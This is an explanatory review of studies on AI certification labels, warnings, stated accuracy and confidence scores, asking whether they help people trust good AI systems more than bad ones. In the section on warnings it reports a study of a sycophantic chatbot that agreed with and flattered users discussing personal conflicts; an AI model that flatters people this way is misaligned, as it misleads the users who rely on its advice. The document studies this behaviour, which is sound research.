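*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, and then rated both again as if the AI had earned the label.

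| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The standardised effects were small to medium, ranging from 0.27 to 0.51. These figures measure the average change relative to how much the change varied between people. Relative to the spread of the original ratings, the largest effect is only about 0.3. The study also had no group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label, so some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed the study's purpose.

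The survey shows that a label can raise trust, but not that it raises trust in the right systems, because the descriptions of the AI never varied in quality. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, continuity of service and fair treatment of users. In 12 accompanying interviews, some people noticed that the criteria left out accuracy and warned that the label could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 interviewees said the "fair user interaction" criterion meant what they had expected.

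Other studies found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance. Seals generally made no difference to participants' trust in an AI system, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) likewise found that the choice of certifier mattered most, and that self-certification had almost no effect. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application more than one for the company's management system, which is sensible because a management system certificate contains no error rates.

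A label's effect may also depend on how good a system already seems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes earlier work that proposed a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which labels no longer raise trust. If that is right, careless certification would increase trust most in the weakest systems.

Warnings have a similar problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tended to agree with them and flatter them. Some saw a warning about this, which lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. With the largest of these effects, about 55 times in 100, a randomly chosen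 person who saw no warning would report more trust than one who saw a warning. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people, so a study that asked only about trust would have overstated how useful they were.

### Stated accuracy and confidence

People may not use a number as intended, even though it seems more informative than a seal. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, with eighty participants in each version of the experiment. Without help, participants were right 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They reached 62 per cent when they saw a model's prediction, and 75 per cent when they were also told that the model was right 87 per cent of the time.

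Lai and Tan then kept the predictions the same but told other participants that the model was less accurate. Even a claim of 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance in this task, made people follow the model more often than no claim. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced how often people followed it by about 10 per cent, back to roughly the level without a claim. Random highlighting of words also made people follow the model more. In this experiment, people seem to have been swayed partly by the mere presence of extra information.

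The effect is not consistent. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), also about detecting deception, an accuracy statement and guidelines did not significantly raise trust. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a high stated accuracy raised trust, but less so once people saw the system perform worse than stated.

A system can instead give a confidence score for each output. These scores are well calibrated if, for example, the system is right in 80 of every 100 cases where it reports 80 per cent. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, such scores helped people adjust their trust from one prediction to the next, whereas explanations of the predictions had no noticeable effect. But well-calibrated scores do not always lead to the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which people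 decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than its accuracy justified. Exaggerated confidence can help when people would otherwise ignore good advice, but it would do harm if the advice were bad.

### Studies that varied the system's quality

The test by Jacovi and colleagues requires systems that differ in quality, and a few experiments have compared such systems. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. No version of a less accurate classifier scored higher for trust than any version of a more accurate one. Trust depended less on how faithfully the explanations reflected the classifier's reasoning.

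People may not notice smaller differences. If a program's error rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent, a manager who checks 20 cases should expect five errors instead of four. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people used an image detector whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The change had no significant effect on their trust, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. People who corrected the detector's mistakes trusted it less, whether or not it improved.

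The most relevant experiment on certificates varied whether an AI system had a certificate and how reliable it was. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of the 2026 study, 644 people used the system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, those who saw a certificate reported more trust (3.53 against 3.19) and slightly less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). After use, the system's reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. People felt more let down by an unreliable system if it had a certificate, which lowered their trust in it. But the certificate also led users of unreliable systems to follow correct advice more often.

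These results are fairly reassuring for tasks where people soon learn whether the AI was right, but less so for hiring, where managers don't learn whether it was right about rejected applicants and their first impression from a certificate could last for years.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documentation helps people choose between AI systems. "Lemons" is the economists' term for bad goods that buyers cannot tell from good ones. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake reviews, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well the system would cope with new cases.

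When participants saw neither score, they used AI too little if few systems were bad and too much if many were. Seeing the accuracy score helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. It did not change how often they used AI overall, so the result is evidence that the score helped people trust the right systems rather than simply trust AI more.

When participants saw both scores in a market with many bad systems, they avoided the bad systems but still handed over only about 58 per cent of predictions, although the good systems were right 90 per cent of the time. They lost about 20 per cent compared with handing over every prediction. Erlei and colleagues suggest that simple, enforceable disclosure may work better than complete reports. But the scores in their experiment were always true, while a real provider can choose a flattering test.

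*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examined how showing lay people a model's limitations affects the gap between their trust and the model's actual performance. The particular examples people saw accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in this gap during the task. Information about the model made a statistically detectable difference in only three of six analyses. A provider that tests its documentation on users should therefore test it with many different examples.

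### What buyers and the public say

Business buyers have more access to evidence than the public, but many still rely on what their suppliers tell them. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten said they had to have "blind faith" in other companies' compliance, and eight said they lacked tools for assessing AI. Three thought ISO standards were no longer sufficient and wanted real-time assessments. Two said auditors faced financial pressure to sign off. The researchers recruited the interviewees from their own networks, so the counts don't measure how common these concerns are among buyers.

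Investors report a similar gap between what they value and what they can judge. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

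The same paper cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 55 per cent among AI experts, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain much of the public's doubt. In a global survey, fewer than half of respondents said they trusted AI systems.

A 2023 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, adherence to standards or an ethics certificate. Among the Swiss participants, 81 per cent preferred an AI with a label, though only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns. These answers show demand for outside checks, but they don't show that people could tell a strict check from a lenient one.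 Low trust is also not always a problem to solve. If companies deserve little confidence, O'Neill would want people's trust in them to be low.

### When can people borrow an expert's judgement?

Supporters of certification argue that non-experts rely on expert judgement all the time, as most passengers do when they board an aircraft they couldn't inspect themselves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who wrote for the Digital Trust Council and propose a certification system, add that voluntary disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage to silent rivals, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives competitors and plaintiffs material to use against it. An independent certificate could reward the better company without requiring it to publish every detail.

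Sceptics reply that a label raises trust regardless of the system's quality. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) points out that competing AI companies may be tempted to misstate how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

Both can be right, because a label's value depends on which systems fail to get it. Suppose 50 of 100 hiring programs are good and 50 are bad.

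| | Good programs certified | Bad programs certified | Chance that a certified program is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | – | – | 50% |
| Strict certifier | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Lenient certifier | 45 | 40 | 53% |

The nine-point rise in trust in the Swiss survey would be far too small for the strict certificate and too large for the lenient one, if people read their trust rating as the chance that a program is good. The experiments suggest that people respond to a certifier's reputation, but people have seldom been able to learn a certifier's failure rate. Certifiers could publish how many systems they reject and how often certified systems later turn out to be faulty. A low rejection rate alone would not prove that a certifier is lenient, since companies with weak systems may not apply.

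The certificate must also cover what the user depends on. A manager who wants to know how often a program rejects good applicants needs a certificate based on that error rate for applicants like hers. In an interview study that OwnYourAI summarises, experts wanted certifiers of medical AI to assess the doctor and the system together. This makes sense because an accurate system can still lead to bad decisions if doctors follow it at the wrong moments.

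Trust will fall when a system gets worse only if the certifier notices and withdraws the certificate, and users find out. Otherwise the certificate could keep trust high long after the system has stopped deserving it. Users also need to be able to act on that information. A rejected applicant usually cannot choose which program assesses her, so a certificate protects her only if the employer, or an authority, stops using programs that lose it.

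Even then, people have to decide whether to trust the certifier, which Jacovi and colleagues treat as a question of trust between people. Baier's distinction fits this case well because a certifier can betray the people who rely on it, for example by taking money to break a promise. The certifier's independence therefore matters as much as its technical skill.

A certifier could test its label before asking the public to rely on it. It would have people use some systems that passed its assessment and some that failed, on a task with a small penalty for mistakes. Only half the people would see the certification results. The label works if those who see the results rely more on the good systems, rely less on the bad ones and make fewer mistakes. The certifier could then have a colleague secretly make one of the certified systems worse, and record how long its auditors take to withdraw the label.
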